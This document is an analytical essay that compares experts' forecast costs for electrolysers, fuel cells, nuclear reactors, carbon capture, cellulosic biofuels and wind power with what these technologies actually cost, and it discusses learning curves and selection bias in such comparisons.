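The researchers told the experts to assume that manufacturers were making 500,000 systems a year. Carmakers have never sold more than a few tens of thousands of fuel-cell vehicles in a year, so nobody has observed the cost at that volume. The closest substitute is an engineering estimate in *Direct hydrogen fuel cell electric vehicle cost analysis*, which puts the cost at $45 per kilowatt for a factory making that many systems with the laboratory technology of 2017. That is slightly less than the experts expected in 2035. Either they were too pessimistic or they doubted that a real factory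 could match the estimate, and nobody can tell which without such a factory.

The experts also expected the United States to have 500 refuelling stations by 2030 and 10,000 by 2050. It had 40 in May 2019 and still had fewer than 100 in 2025, so the number would have to grow more than fivefold in five years to match the 2030 forecast.

### Electrolysers

The two main kinds of electrolyser are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Alkaline electrolysers use a liquid electrolyte and cheap metals such as nickel, while PEM electrolysers use a solid membrane with platinum and iridium, which are scarce. Both split water in a stack of cells, which needs pumps, compressors and other equipment, as well as engineers and builders to install it.

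The review *Water electrolysis* describes a 2014 elicitation in which Bertuccioli and colleagues questioned 22 people from industry and universities. The respondents expected the cost of alkaline systems to fall from $1,100 per kilowatt in 2015 to $700 in 2030, with a range of $450 to $950. They expected PEM systems to fall from $1,900 to $900, with a range of $300 to $1,500.

Schmidt and colleagues (2017) questioned ten experts for *Future Cost and Performance of Water Electrolysis*. The experts thought that more research funding would lower electrolysers' capital costs by 0–24%, and that larger-scale production alone would lower them by 17–30%. They forecast that alkaline systems would cost €800 to €1,300 per kilowatt in 2020.

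The table below compares the 2014 forecasts with recent costs, adjusting for inflation and assuming that forecast costs fall by the same percentage each year between 2015 and 2030. The project costs come from CRU, a consultancy, and the 2022 cost of PEM equipment comes from *Recent Advances in Polymer Electrolyte Membrane Water Electrolyzer Stack Development Studies*. The cost of a Chinese stack comes from *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026).

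| What is compared | Forecast per kilowatt | Recent cost | Forecast divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaline, whole project | $1,110 | $2,000 | 0.56 |
| Alkaline, Chinese stack only | $1,110 | $100 | 11 |
| PEM, whole project | $1,600 | $3,000 | 0.53 |
| PEM, equipment before installation, 2022 | $1,660 | $1,000 | 1.7 |

"The cost of an electrolyser" fails the clarity test, and whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on what it includes. They were far too optimistic judged by the cost of whole projects, but too pessimistic judged by equipment prices. The Chinese figure exaggerates their pessimism because it covers only the stack, while the forecast was for a whole system. But even if the stack made up just a fifth of the cost of a Chinese system, the system would cost $500, less than half the forecast. The project figures exaggerate the experts' optimism to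 the extent that their forecasts left out construction, which is unclear from the review's summary.

Sources also disagree about the direction of project costs. BloombergNEF called its 2024 price survey "Rising Costs, Glitchy Tech", whereas CRU describes alkaline costs as relatively stable and PEM costs as more exposed to iridium and platinum prices. CleanTechnica's *Major Organizations Low Cost Estimates on Hydrogen Electrolyzer Systems Indefensible* (2025), an opinion piece, points out that agencies and industry groups have raised their cost projections every year since about 2020 and argues that the projections are still far too low. The project costs in the table would have to fall by about a third in four years to come within the experts' ranges for 2030.

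The ten experts questioned in 2017 expected system lifetimes to converge on 60,000 to 90,000 hours of operation. PEM stacks lasted about 40,000 hours in 2022, and the target for 2026 was 80,000. The experts expected almost no improvement in efficiency.

### One learning rate, several forecasts

Forecasters who use Wright's law to get around these disagreements still have to decide whose production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins show how much this choice matters by keeping the learning rate for stacks at 20% and changing only which production they count.

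By the end of 2024, the world had installed about 22.6 gigawatts of alkaline electrolysers, mostly in chlorine factories, and 1.1 gigawatts of PEM electrolysers. If the world adds another 100 gigawatts, half of each kind, the effect on PEM costs depends on whether the two kinds share a learning curve. If they do, capacity grows from 23.7 to 123.7 gigawatts, or 2.4 doublings, which would cut the cost of a $600 PEM stack to about $350. If PEM manufacturers learn only from making PEM stacks, the relevant growth is from 1.1 to 51.1 gigawatts, or 5.5 doublings, which would cut the cost to about $175.

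Forecast costs are lower when PEM electrolysers are assumed to share less knowledge with other types, because Wright's law ties cost reductions to doublings of cumulative production, and a small base doubles quickly. To bring a PEM stack from $600 to $300, buyers would have to spend about $60 billion on stacks if all electrolysers share a learning curve, but about $3 billion if PEM has its own. Reaching $100 would take $890 billion with a shared curve and $41 billion with a separate one.

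Learning can also split by region. If Chinese and Western manufacturers don't exchange staff, equipment or designs, making stacks in China doesn't lower the cost of making them in Europe. Each region then has to double its own cumulative production to get the same cost reduction, so lowering costs everywhere takes more production in total. A single global curve would leave out both this effect and the existing cost gap between Chinese and Western alkaline stacks.

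Most of a project's cost lies outside the stack, in the supporting equipment and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume that these costs fall by 10% with each doubling of capacity. Builders might learn from projects anywhere in the world or only from those in their own region. Under one forecast of capacity in 2030, the American cost is about $215 per kilowatt lower with worldwide learning than with regional learning. The assumption about where builders learn and the choice of curve for the stack together change the cost of hydrogen in the United States by up to $0.75 per kilogram, while hydrogen made from natural gas there costs only about $1 per kilogram.

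The calculations illustrate the effect of each assumption but don't show which one is correct. An expert forecasting the cost of a PEM system has to make the same choices, usually without stating them, so two experts with the same learning rate and view of the market can still produce forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

### Deployment that arrived and deployment that did not

Batteries had a large market before most of the elicitations began, because phones and laptops already used lithium-ion cells. Electric cars then added to that market. Carmakers sold only about 40,000 electric vehicles in 2011, but RenewEconomy reported in 2015 that the number on the road had doubled every year since. The European experts disagreed about costs partly because they disagreed about how many batteries would be made. Most of them worked on battery technology, and they were less comfortable forecasting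 car sales than chemistry.

Hydrogen companies announced a similar expansion but mostly did not build it. According to Atouife and Jenkins, by 2024 developers had announced 520 gigawatts of electrolyser projects but had made final investment decisions on only 20 gigawatts. Schmidt's experts had expected larger-scale production alone to cut costs by 17–30%, and the fuel-cell experts had been told to assume mass production. Their forecasts may have been reasonable for a world in which customers ordered enough equipment to support production on that scale.

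Even with more orders, electrolyser costs might not have fallen as battery costs did. A battery pack leaves the factory nearly finished, whereas much of an electrolyser's cost is incurred on the building site. A PEM stack costs about $600 per kilowatt and a whole project about $3,000, so even a free stack would cut the project's cost by only about a fifth.

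## Nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels: elicited costs and what happened

Most of a nuclear reactor's cost comes from on-site construction. Experts surveyed in the early 2010s expected a new reactor in 2030 to cost about the same as in 2010, or somewhat more. American and European reactors finished since then have cost about twice the typical forecast, while recent Chinese reactors have cost about half of it. Forecasts for carbon capture and cellulosic biofuels are harder to assess because companies built few plants and closed several of them.

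### The nuclear forecasts

The Harvard and Milan groups that ran two of the solar elicitations also surveyed 30 American and 30 European nuclear specialists online in 2010. Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues, in *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*, asked for the overnight capital cost in 2030 of three kinds of reactor: large water-cooled reactors like those already on sale, "fourth-generation" designs with coolants such as sodium or helium, and small modular reactors of less than 300 megawatts. The costs were in 2010 dollars and excluded the owner's costs, such as preparing the site and connecting it to the grid.

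Assuming research funding stayed the same, nearly all the experts put their central estimate for a large reactor between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt. A typical 10th–90th percentile range was $2,000 to $8,000. Half the Americans and 40% of the Europeans expected large reactors to become more expensive, and only about a fifth of the experts expected a modest fall. More than three quarters thought small reactors would cost more per kilowatt than large ones. Most best estimates for small reactors were between $4,000 and $7,000.

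The experts' answers implied that each doubling of public research spending would cut the cost of large reactors by only 1.4% and of the other two kinds by only about 5%. Most still recommended two to three times the current budget, mainly to improve safety, waste management and the use of uranium. *Can Innovation Make Nuclear Energy Cheap?*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the survey, called the experts "very pessimistic" about reducing costs through research.

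*Exploring the Deployment Potential of Small Modular Reactors* (Abdulla, 2014) describes more detailed interviews that Abdulla, Inês Azevedo and Granger Morgan conducted with 16 experts. Twelve of the experts worked for American reactor vendors, three were contractors to those firms and one worked at a national laboratory. The researchers gave them technical descriptions of two small water-cooled designs and asked what a customer would pay the vendor, in 2012 dollars. They told the experts to assume a favourable regulator and a design that the vendor had already built several times.

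The experts first gave the ends of a 90% range, then a median. They then gave the probabilities that the cost would be below $4,000 and above $6,000, and revised their answers if these probabilities were inconsistent with the range and median.

| Plant | Experts' medians per kilowatt | Lowest and highest ends of 90% ranges | Average building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,000-megawatt reactor | $2,600–6,600 | $1,000–10,000 | 57 months |
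| One 225-megawatt reactor | $3,200–7,100 | $1,800–12,200 | 38 months |
| One 45-megawatt reactor | $4,000–16,300 | $2,000–25,500 | 33 months |

For the smallest reactor, 11 experts gave medians that averaged $5,800, while the other five gave figures up to two or three times higher. These five argued that costs per kilowatt rise steeply as reactors get smaller. Most of the 16 doubted that factory production would fully make up for the lost economies of scale, although all but two thought that putting several small reactors on one site would lower the cost of each.

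Thirteen of the 16 medians for the large reactor fell between $4,100 and $6,100. Abdulla suggests that such close agreement may be a sign of overconfidence, given the industry's history of overruns. Nuclear experts were also surer of their forecasts than solar experts. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined answers from 67 experts in the two projects and found that the span between the 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58% of the median, compared with 89% for solar power. Among the nuclear experts, academics tended to give the lowest costs.

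### What large reactors have cost

The best American test of the elicited nuclear costs is Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, two 1,150-megawatt reactors of Westinghouse's AP1000 design. They came online seven years late and $17 billion over budget, according to RTO Insider's *NIA*. *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (Shirvan, 2024) puts their realized overnight cost at $11,000 per kilowatt, including owner's costs.

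Comparing this figure with the 2010 survey requires removing owner's costs and converting to 2010 dollars. Shirvan estimates that cutting engineering, procurement and construction costs by 45% would cut the overnight cost by 40%, which implies that owner's costs make up about 11% of the total. Without them, the figure is about $9,800 per kilowatt. The midpoint of construction was around 2018, when consumer prices were 15% higher than in 2010, so the cost in 2010 dollars is about $8,500. Shirvan also estimates that the same plant would cost $15,000 per kilowatt if built at 2024 prices, which is about $9,300 after the same two adjustments.

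The geometric midpoint of the experts' range of $3,000–6,000 is $4,240, which is half the realized cost, a logarithmic error of -0.7. The realized cost was just above a typical 10th–90th percentile range.

The table compares other plants in the same way. The figures for Flamanville 3 in France and Hinkley Point C in England, which is still under construction, come from EDF, the French state utility. The €11 billion cost of Finland's Olkiluoto 3 comes from *$1 Billion boondoggle; Votgle Nuclear Folly*, an article by the anti-nuclear campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. *Realizing renewable resilience* gives the cost of Barakah, four Korean-designed reactors in the United Arab Emirates, from the Emirati nuclear company. The Chinese figures are budgets for recently approved reactors. These conversions are rougher than Vogtle's because they use market exchange rates and include any owner's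 costs.

| Plant | Reported cost per kilowatt | In 2010 dollars | $4,240 forecast divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $11,000 | $8,500 | 0.50 |
| Olkiluoto 3 | €6,900 | $8,600 | 0.50 |
| Flamanville 3 | €8,100 | $8,300 | 0.51 |
| Hinkley Point C, 2024 estimate | £9,500–10,700 | $13,400–15,100 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Barakah | $4,357 | $4,000 | 1.1 |
| Recent Chinese reactors | $2,500–3,000 | $1,700–2,100 | 2.0–2.4 |

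The comparison with Olkiluoto also depends on whose cost is counted. The Finnish buyer had a fixed-price contract and spent a little under €6 billion, and the French vendor absorbed most of the rest. Abdulla's experts were forecasting what a customer would pay. Olkiluoto cost its buyer roughly $5,000 per kilowatt, which is in the middle of the experts' median estimates.

Vogtle took about 130 months to build, more than twice the 57 months that Abdulla's experts forecast on average. The experts could object to Vogtle as a test, because they were forecasting a design that the vendor had built before, and Vogtle was the first AP1000 plant finished in the United States. Chinese experience gives this objection some support. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, report that the first four AP1000s in China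 took almost as long as Vogtle. In the second series, which began in 2019, builders are reaching construction milestones in about half the time.

There are still only forecasts of whether repetition would do the same in America. In their moderate scenario, Spangler and colleagues project $10,000 per kilowatt for the next American AP1000 plant, $7,800 for the one after it and $6,200 for the fourth. Only the fourth, at about $4,300 in 2010 dollars, would match the midpoint of the 2010 survey. The next plant would take seven years to build and couldn't be ready by 2030, so Vogtle will probably still be the only American evidence for checking the elicited forecasts for that year.

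### Small reactors

In 2013, Carnegie Mellon University reported that the American regulator expected to license the first small water-cooled reactors in the early 2020s. The regulator certified a design from the company NuScale in 2023. That November, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled a six-reactor, 462-megawatt plant in Idaho that would have been the first to use NuScale's reactors. The plant's estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt.

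That estimate included financing and future inflation, so it isn't an overnight cost. Even if those items and the owner's costs made up half of it, the rest would be about $7,200 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, above the range that contained most of the 2010 survey's best estimates. NuScale had also enlarged its reactor in steps from 45 megawatts to 77, as the five dissenting experts in Abdulla's interviews would have advised.

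Ontario approved a budget of C$20.9 billion in 2025 for four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington, the first of which is under construction. This is about US$12,500 per kilowatt, or $8,900 in 2012 dollars. That is well above the highest median estimate from Abdulla's experts for a 225-megawatt reactor, $7,100, but below the top of their widest 90% range. The budget also covers some costs that the experts left out. In China, builders started the 125-megawatt Linglong One in July 2021 and planned to take nearly five years, whereas the experts expected about three for a small reactor that the vendor had built before.

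The experts therefore seem to have been right that small reactors would cost more per kilowatt than large ones, at least outside China, but too optimistic about how much they would cost. Shirvan also projects higher costs for small reactors, with electricity from a mature 300-megawatt design about 45% more expensive than from a mature AP1000. *Advanced Nuclear Energy Pathways for a Net‐Zero World*, a 2026 review, still gives a low estimate of $4,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt for small reactors and names NuScale's design and the one at Darlington as examples.

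Experts, mostly the Americans, were also too optimistic about when fourth-generation reactors would be ready. Almost three quarters of the American experts in the 2010 survey expected some of these designs to be fully commercial by 2030 without extra funding. With four years left, American developers are still working on their first commercial plants. Over half of the European experts did not expect their main project to reach the market until after 2035.

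### Why the nuclear forecasts missed

The experts seem to have forecast what a reactor should cost if the project is well managed, rather than what it was likely to cost. Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues note that the industry usually quotes estimates for well-managed projects, and that their experts appeared to do the same. Abdulla's instructions went further and excluded the problems of a first plant. Such a forecast can describe the engineering fairly and still mislead a utility that has to pay for everything that goes wrong.

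Shirvan attributes 65% of what a second project could save by avoiding the causes of Vogtle's overrun to three of them: inexperienced staff, a new licensing process and a design that was incomplete when construction began. Late supplies and the original contractor's bankruptcy also added to the cost. Specialists in reactor technology have no particular advantage in foreseeing these problems, just as the solar specialists had none in foreseeing the growth of the market.

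Gambhir and colleagues compared Abdulla's interviews, a British engineering assessment and a learning-curve forecast with nuclear costs over the 2010s and found that costs rose faster than any of the three had projected. They blame the overruns common in very large projects, the lack of a standard design, growing reactor size and complexity, and fragmented ownership. They also cite research that describes nuclear construction as a declining industry, in which skills become scarce as suppliers leave and projects fail. Their cost series comes from annual estimates by the investment bank Lazard, so it is weaker evidence than the accounts of finished plants. Gambhir and colleagues also concede that such explanations are easy to fit to a technology's history afterwards.

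Earlier research had already found that nuclear costs rose as the United States and France built more reactors. Verdolini and colleagues found the elicited costs more optimistic than these trends justified. Many experts expected costs to rise, but few expected an increase as large as those in the past.

### Carbon capture on power plants

Carbon capture equipment separates carbon dioxide from a power plant's gases so that the operator can store it underground. Verdolini and colleagues list seven elicitations on the subject. In one, published in 2011, Chung and colleagues at Duke University asked 13 American experts about fitting capture equipment to existing coal plants. The experts thought that amines, solvents that absorb carbon dioxide, were closest to commercial use but had little room to become cheaper. They thought that chilled ammonia and burning coal in nearly pure oxygen had more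 potential but also a greater risk of not working at full scale.

The ranking has held up. Both North American coal plants that have run capture equipment at commercial scale use amines. Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan started in 2014 and Petra Nova in Texas in 2017. An American utility tested chilled ammonia in a pilot plant but dropped its plans for a full-sized one in 2011. In 2015, the US government withdrew from FutureGen, the leading project to burn coal in oxygen.

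Two plants are too few to show a trend in costs. Petra Nova's owners shut down its capture equipment in 2020, when the price of the oil it helped to extract collapsed, and restarted it three years later. The most expensive attempt was Kemper in Mississippi, which was designed to turn coal into gas and remove the carbon before burning it. Its cost rose from an approved budget of about $2.9 billion to $7.5 billion, and in 2017 the owner gave up and ran the plant on natural gas without capture. Shirvan compared the cost of reactors with a projection for 2050 of the cost of gas plants with capture.

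### Cellulosic biofuels

Cellulosic biofuels are made from straw, wood and other tough plant material instead of sugar or grain. Baker and Keisler published an American elicitation on them in 2011 that considered research budgets of $13 million, $201 million and $838 million a year. Fiorese and colleagues published one in 2013 with 15 European experts, which considered budgets of $168 million to $336 million. Verdolini and colleagues converted the answers to a common measure, the production cost excluding raw material. The experts' median forecasts implied that biofuel costs would keep falling at close to their historical rate.

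The cellulosic fuel industry hardly developed. In 2007, Congress called for 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel a year by 2022. Three large American plants opened in 2014 and 2015. Abengoa's plant in Kansas closed after about a year, and DuPont's in Iowa closed after two. POET and DSM stopped commercial production at their Iowa plant within about five years. Most of the fuel that American regulators now count as cellulosic is gas from landfills and similar sources.

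The closed plants don't supply a usable cost, so they can't show that the forecasts were far too optimistic. DuPont's plant cost about $225 million and could in theory make 30 million gallons a year. At a 10% cost of finance over 20 years, its capital cost would be $0.88 per gallon at full output and $8.80 at a tenth of that. Neither figure shows what a working industry would have paid. The plants also opened just as the oil price halved, so they could have met their cost forecasts and still lost money.

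### Technologies that leave no cost record

Checking old forecasts requires realized costs, preferably for a run of years. Solar panels and batteries have these records because customers bought so many of them. A comparison that requires a series of costs will leave out cellulosic fuel and carbon capture equipment, which lack one. Low costs attract buyers, and under Wright's law more production lowers costs further, so the technologies with good records are disproportionately those that did better than people expected.

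A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose experts forecast that ten technologies will each fall from $100 to $50. Five fall to $25 and sell widely, while the other five stay at $100 and nobody buys them. The logarithmic errors are +0.69 for the first five and -0.69 for the rest, so the forecasts are unbiased on average. A researcher who can score only the five successes will find that the experts overestimated each cost by a factor of two.

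Failed projects can also drop out of the data within a single technology. Utilities in South Carolina spent about $9 billion on two AP1000 reactors and abandoned them in 2017. The reactors never produced electricity, so they have no cost per kilowatt and don't appear in the table above. NuScale's cancelled plant is missing too. The historical trends used for comparison can also be selective. For biofuels, Verdolini and colleagues used the record of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, which had already succeeded.

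The errors reported so far give a rough idea of how much the choice of technologies could matter. Based on mainly Western costs, the central solar forecast has a logarithmic error of +1.8 and the European battery forecast one of +1.7. The errors for large reactors (-0.7) and whole electrolyser projects (about -0.6) are negative, meaning that experts underestimated those costs. Solar panels and batteries alone would suggest that experts overestimate costs more than fivefold. Across all four technologies, the average error is about +0.5, an overestimate by a factor of 1.7.

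Adding carbon capture and cellulosic biofuels would bring the average error to zero if each had cost about three times its forecast. Replacing the European battery forecast with the British one, whose error was +0.8, lowers that multiple to about two. Both multiples are plausible, given that Kemper cost 2.6 times its approved budget. The selection problem could therefore account for much of the apparent pessimism in an average across technologies. It can't explain the errors on solar panels and batteries themselves, which matter most to anyone forecasting a technology that is already selling well.

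The argument does not fit nuclear power neatly either. Large reactors have realized costs, but whether the forecasts were too high or too low depends on the country. Compared with Chinese costs, the forecasts for solar panels, reactors and electrolysers were all too high, with those for reactors too high by a factor of about two. The experts came from the United States and Europe and were presumably thinking of reactors there. Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues had wanted to include specialists from Asia and Russia as well, but lacked the resources.

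## Wind power: the same survey run twice

In 2015, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners asked wind specialists what wind power would cost in the future. Over the next five years, costs fell about three times as far as the typical expert had forecast. The researchers repeated the survey in 2020, with similar questions and many new respondents.

When different groups run separate surveys, a change in the forecasts may come from new evidence or just from new questions. That problem weakened the finding that solar forecasts barely moved between 2007 and 2011. When a survey is repeated with much the same questions, a change is more likely to reflect what the experts have learned. A second panel also lets researchers check patterns in the first, such as one kind of expert forecasting better than another.

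### The two surveys

*Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) describes the first survey, which ran online from October to December 2015. It covered onshore turbines, offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, and offshore turbines on floating platforms, which existed only as demonstration projects. The median respondent spent 49 minutes on the survey, much less than the hours some solar and battery experts spent in interviews.

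The researchers asked for the levelized cost of a typical new project, excluding the cost of connecting it to the grid. A typical project meant the one in the middle if all projects were ranked by cost. They asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles before the median. The range was supposed to cover uncertainty about the whole industry, not differences between windy and calm sites.

Unlike most earlier energy elicitations, the survey did not specify a research budget or level of deployment. Experts had to assume that interest rates, inflation, exchange rates and the prices of materials such as steel would not change. In the 2020 survey, they had to make the same assumptions and ignore the short-term effects of the pandemic.

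| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 482 | 645 |
| Replies | 163 | 140 |
| Starting year | 2014 | 2019 |
| Years forecast | 2020, 2030, 2050 | 2025, 2035, 2050 |
| Median change after 16 years, onshore | -24% | -27% |
| Median change after 16 years, fixed offshore | -30% | -35% |
| Median change after 16 years, floating | -25% | -17% |

The changes for floating turbines are measured from the starting cost of fixed turbines, because there were no commercial floating projects to take a starting cost from.

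### Costs by 2019

The 2015 panel's median forecast was a 10% fall in the costs of both onshore and fixed offshore wind by 2020. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared the panel's forecasts with several published estimates of actual costs. Onshore costs fell by 28–36% between 2014 and 2019, and offshore costs by 28–49%. The onshore fall already exceeded the panel's median forecast for 2030, and by the highest estimate it also exceeded the 35% fall forecast for 2050.

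The onshore forecast for 2020 was 1.25 to 1.41 times the actual cost in 2019, a logarithmic error of +0.22 to +0.34. The offshore forecast was 1.25 to 1.76 times the actual cost, an error of +0.22 to +0.57. Spread over five years, the onshore error is 4 to 7 percentage points a year, compared with about 9 for the central solar forecast from 2007.

The experts' ranges were also too narrow. The median expert thought there was only a 10% chance that onshore costs would fall by more than 44% by 2030, which is equivalent to a fall of 17% by 2019 at a steady rate. Onshore costs fell by much more than that by 2019, and offshore costs also fell faster than the great majority of experts predicted in their low-cost forecasts.

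The instruction about interest rates and materials explains only a little of the error. Interest rates and material prices both fell after 2014, but Wiser and colleagues estimate that this accounts for perhaps 5% of the onshore cost. Without it, onshore costs would still have fallen by roughly 24–33%.

The researchers suggest several other causes. Many governments stopped paying wind farms a fixed price and began awarding contracts by auction, which pushed developers and their suppliers to cut costs. Offshore wind companies started making foundations and other parts on an industrial scale and, as they gained experience, set aside less money for problems. The researchers can't say how much each cause contributed.

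### Turbine size

The 2015 panel did better on turbine size, which affects costs because a wind farm with larger turbines needs fewer of them. Taller towers and longer blades also capture more energy.

| New turbines, average megawatts | 2014 | Forecast for 2030 | Actual in 2019 | Share of forecast growth completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America | 1.9 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 44% |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.1 | 48% |
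| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 | 11 | 7.0 | 47% |

The 2019 figure for North America covers only the United States. Five of the 16 years (31%) had passed, so turbines were growing about one and a half times as fast as the experts expected. Over the same five years, onshore costs fell by 117–150% of the drop expected by 2030, about four to five times the expected pace.

The wind experts had named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, so they were right about the main engineering change but misjudged its effect on costs. The solar specialists had likewise forecast the efficiency of panels better than their price. The wind experts' forecast for the size of American turbines eventually proved too low, as the average new turbine reached 3.4 megawatts in 2023, seven years ahead of the forecast.

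### The lower starting point

The 2020 panel's cost forecasts for 2050 were lower than the 2015 panel's by 43% for onshore wind and 54% for fixed offshore wind. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* that the middle halves of the two panels' estimates barely overlapped.

Most of this change came from the lower starting cost. The 2015 panel expected onshore costs to fall by 35% between 2014 and 2050, and the 2020 panel expected a 37% fall between 2019 and 2050. If the second panel had applied the 35% fall to its own starting cost, its 2050 forecast would still have been 41% below the first panel's. For fixed offshore wind, the two panels expected falls of 41% and 49%. Applying the 41% fall to the second panel's starting cost gives a 2050 forecast 47% below the first panel's, instead of 54%. These figures are approximate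 because they combine medians from different questions.

The experts had therefore accepted the new, lower costs but did not expect them to keep falling as fast. Onshore costs had fallen by about a third in five years, yet the 2020 panel expected a further 27% fall to take 16 years. This may have been a sensible response to a one-off drop, or the same caution that had made the 2015 forecasts too high.

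A change in the survey complicates the comparison. In 2015, the researchers provided default starting costs of $79 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind and $169 for fixed offshore wind, which the experts could replace with their own. Of the 134 who answered about onshore wind, 103 kept the $79, and the rest gave a median of $64. Some of those who kept the default may have agreed with it, but others were probably saving time, and the figure may have anchored their forecasts.

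In 2020, the researchers required every expert to supply a starting cost. The calculation for 2050 implies that the onshore starting cost was 41% lower than in 2015, more than the actual fall of 28–36%. Some of the difference may therefore come from the new question. If the $79 was too high for many experts, replacing it would have lowered the second panel's forecasts even if costs had stayed the same.

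### Would extrapolation have done better?

Wiser and colleagues defend expert elicitation partly by arguing that other methods did no better. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) calls virtually all the forecasts from around 2015 "to put it bluntly, wrong". The 2015 panel was more optimistic than most of these forecasts about onshore wind, but less optimistic than many about offshore wind.

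For onshore wind, the comparison with Wright's law supports the researchers, because the rule would also have underestimated the fall in costs. Estimates of the long-term learning rate, the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative capacity, ranged from 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 the rate was 35–46%. That rate and the actual fall in costs imply that capacity grew by about three quarters of a doubling. A forecaster who knew this in advance and used the long-term rates would have predicted a fall of 8–15% by 2019. The panel had predicted 10% by 2020.

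A forecaster using a learning curve could also have done worse. Wiser and colleagues point out that most published learning rates for wind covered only the cost of building the plant, and that recent estimates of these rates were 6–9%. Over three quarters of a doubling, such rates imply a fall of only 5–7%. According to Berkeley Lab's *Experts Predictions for Future Wind Energy Costs Drop Significantly* (2021), forecasts that consider only construction costs capture at most about 45% of the possible savings. The rest come from higher output, longer life, and cheaper upkeep and finance.

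The case for the experts is stronger for offshore wind. Some studies found that offshore costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, so extending the trend would probably have meant predicting a further rise, whereas the experts correctly expected a fall. But a forecast of no change would have had an error of +0.33 to +0.67, and the 10% fall the experts expected removed only a sixth to a third of that error.

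This evidence supports a fairly modest defence, that the experts did about as well as a learning curve onshore and better offshore over a single five-year period. Anyone can calculate a learning curve in a few minutes, so a survey of 163 specialists has to offer something more. Wiser and colleagues argue that it offers probabilities, which few other methods estimate directly. But the experts had given outcomes like the actual one a probability of less than 10%, both onshore and offshore. Forecasters can also put a range around an extrapolation, based on the past errors of similar extrapolations.

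Both methods may have failed more because of the period than because of their own flaws. Auctions, cheap finance and a jump in turbine size came at the same time, and a past average can't predict such a combination. Five years is also a short test for forecasts that run to 2050, as the researchers acknowledge.

### The more accurate experts

Wiser and colleagues also tested which members of the 2015 panel had forecast costs most accurately. Before the survey, the organisers had identified 42 "leading experts". The 22 who replied forecast offshore costs better than the rest of the panel. For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know about whole turbines, wind farms or markets rather than single components, and to be familiar with several regions. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy.

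The better forecasters had also given lower medians and left a wider gap between their median and low-cost forecasts. But when costs fall faster than nearly everyone expected, the most optimistic experts will score best whether or not they had good reasons for their optimism. A wide gap on the low side helps for the same reason. If costs had risen instead, the test might have favoured different people.

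The researchers used the second survey to check whether the leading experts' forecasts still differed from everyone else's. They enlarged the leading group to 184, of whom 55 replied. In 2015, the leading experts had expected the cost of fixed-bottom offshore wind to fall by 35% by 2030, compared with 29% for everyone else. In 2020, the two groups expected almost the same fall by 2035, 35% and 34%. The leading experts were somewhat more optimistic about onshore wind, but the differences were not statistically significant. The larger group was probably less select, so the 2020 results don't show that the 2015 difference was luck.

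Differences between types of employer were even less stable. In 2015, the median turbine manufacturer expected the cost of fixed-bottom offshore wind to fall by 9% by 2030, while the median for project developers and their contractors and financiers was 36%. In 2020, manufacturers expected a fall of 43% by 2035 and the developer group expected 28%. Only nine manufacturers and 15 respondents in the developer group answered the question in 2020, so a few individuals could have produced the reversal. Giving developers more weight because of the 2015 survey would have made the 2020 forecast more pessimistic.

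### The 2020 forecasts for 2025

Soon after the second survey, the conditions that experts had been told to hold constant changed sharply. US interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023. Steel, shipping and other inputs became more expensive after 2021, and Western turbine makers raised their prices after heavy losses.

Financing costs have a large effect on the levelized cost of wind power, as calculated with the surveys' formula, which Wiser and colleagues set out and which also allows for tax. The 2015 survey's standard onshore project cost $1,800 per kilowatt to build and $60 per kilowatt a year to run, and produced 35% of its theoretical maximum output for 20 years. With a financing cost of 8%, its levelized cost is $79 per megawatt-hour. At 10%, it is $90, or 14% more. Raising the financing cost of the standard offshore project from 10% to 12% also adds about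 14%. A two-point rise in financing costs can therefore more than offset the entire fall in onshore costs that the panel expected by 2025.

That expected fall can be estimated from the forecasts for 2035. At a steady yearly rate, a 27% fall over 16 years would mean an 11% fall after six years, and the 35% fall expected for fixed offshore wind would mean a 15% fall.

The table compares these figures with two sets of estimates, adjusted for inflation. IRENA's global averages for onshore wind were $45 per megawatt-hour in 2019 and $34 in 2024, and its offshore averages were $93 and $79. The investment bank Lazard put unsubsidised onshore wind in the United States at $28–54 in 2019 and $37–86 in 2025.

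| | Forecast change by 2025 | Actual change | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, world, to 2024 | -11% | -38% | 1.4 |
| Offshore, world, to 2024 | -15% | -30% | 1.2 |
| Onshore, United States, to 2025 | -11% | +5% to +26% | 0.71–0.85 |

The 2020 panel overestimated wind costs globally but underestimated them in the United States. Lazard assumes the same financing cost in both years, so higher interest rates don't explain the US error. More expensive equipment explains some of it, as does Lazard's decision to include less windy sites, which raises the top of its cost range. At the bottom of the range, which those sites affect least, costs rose by only 5%.

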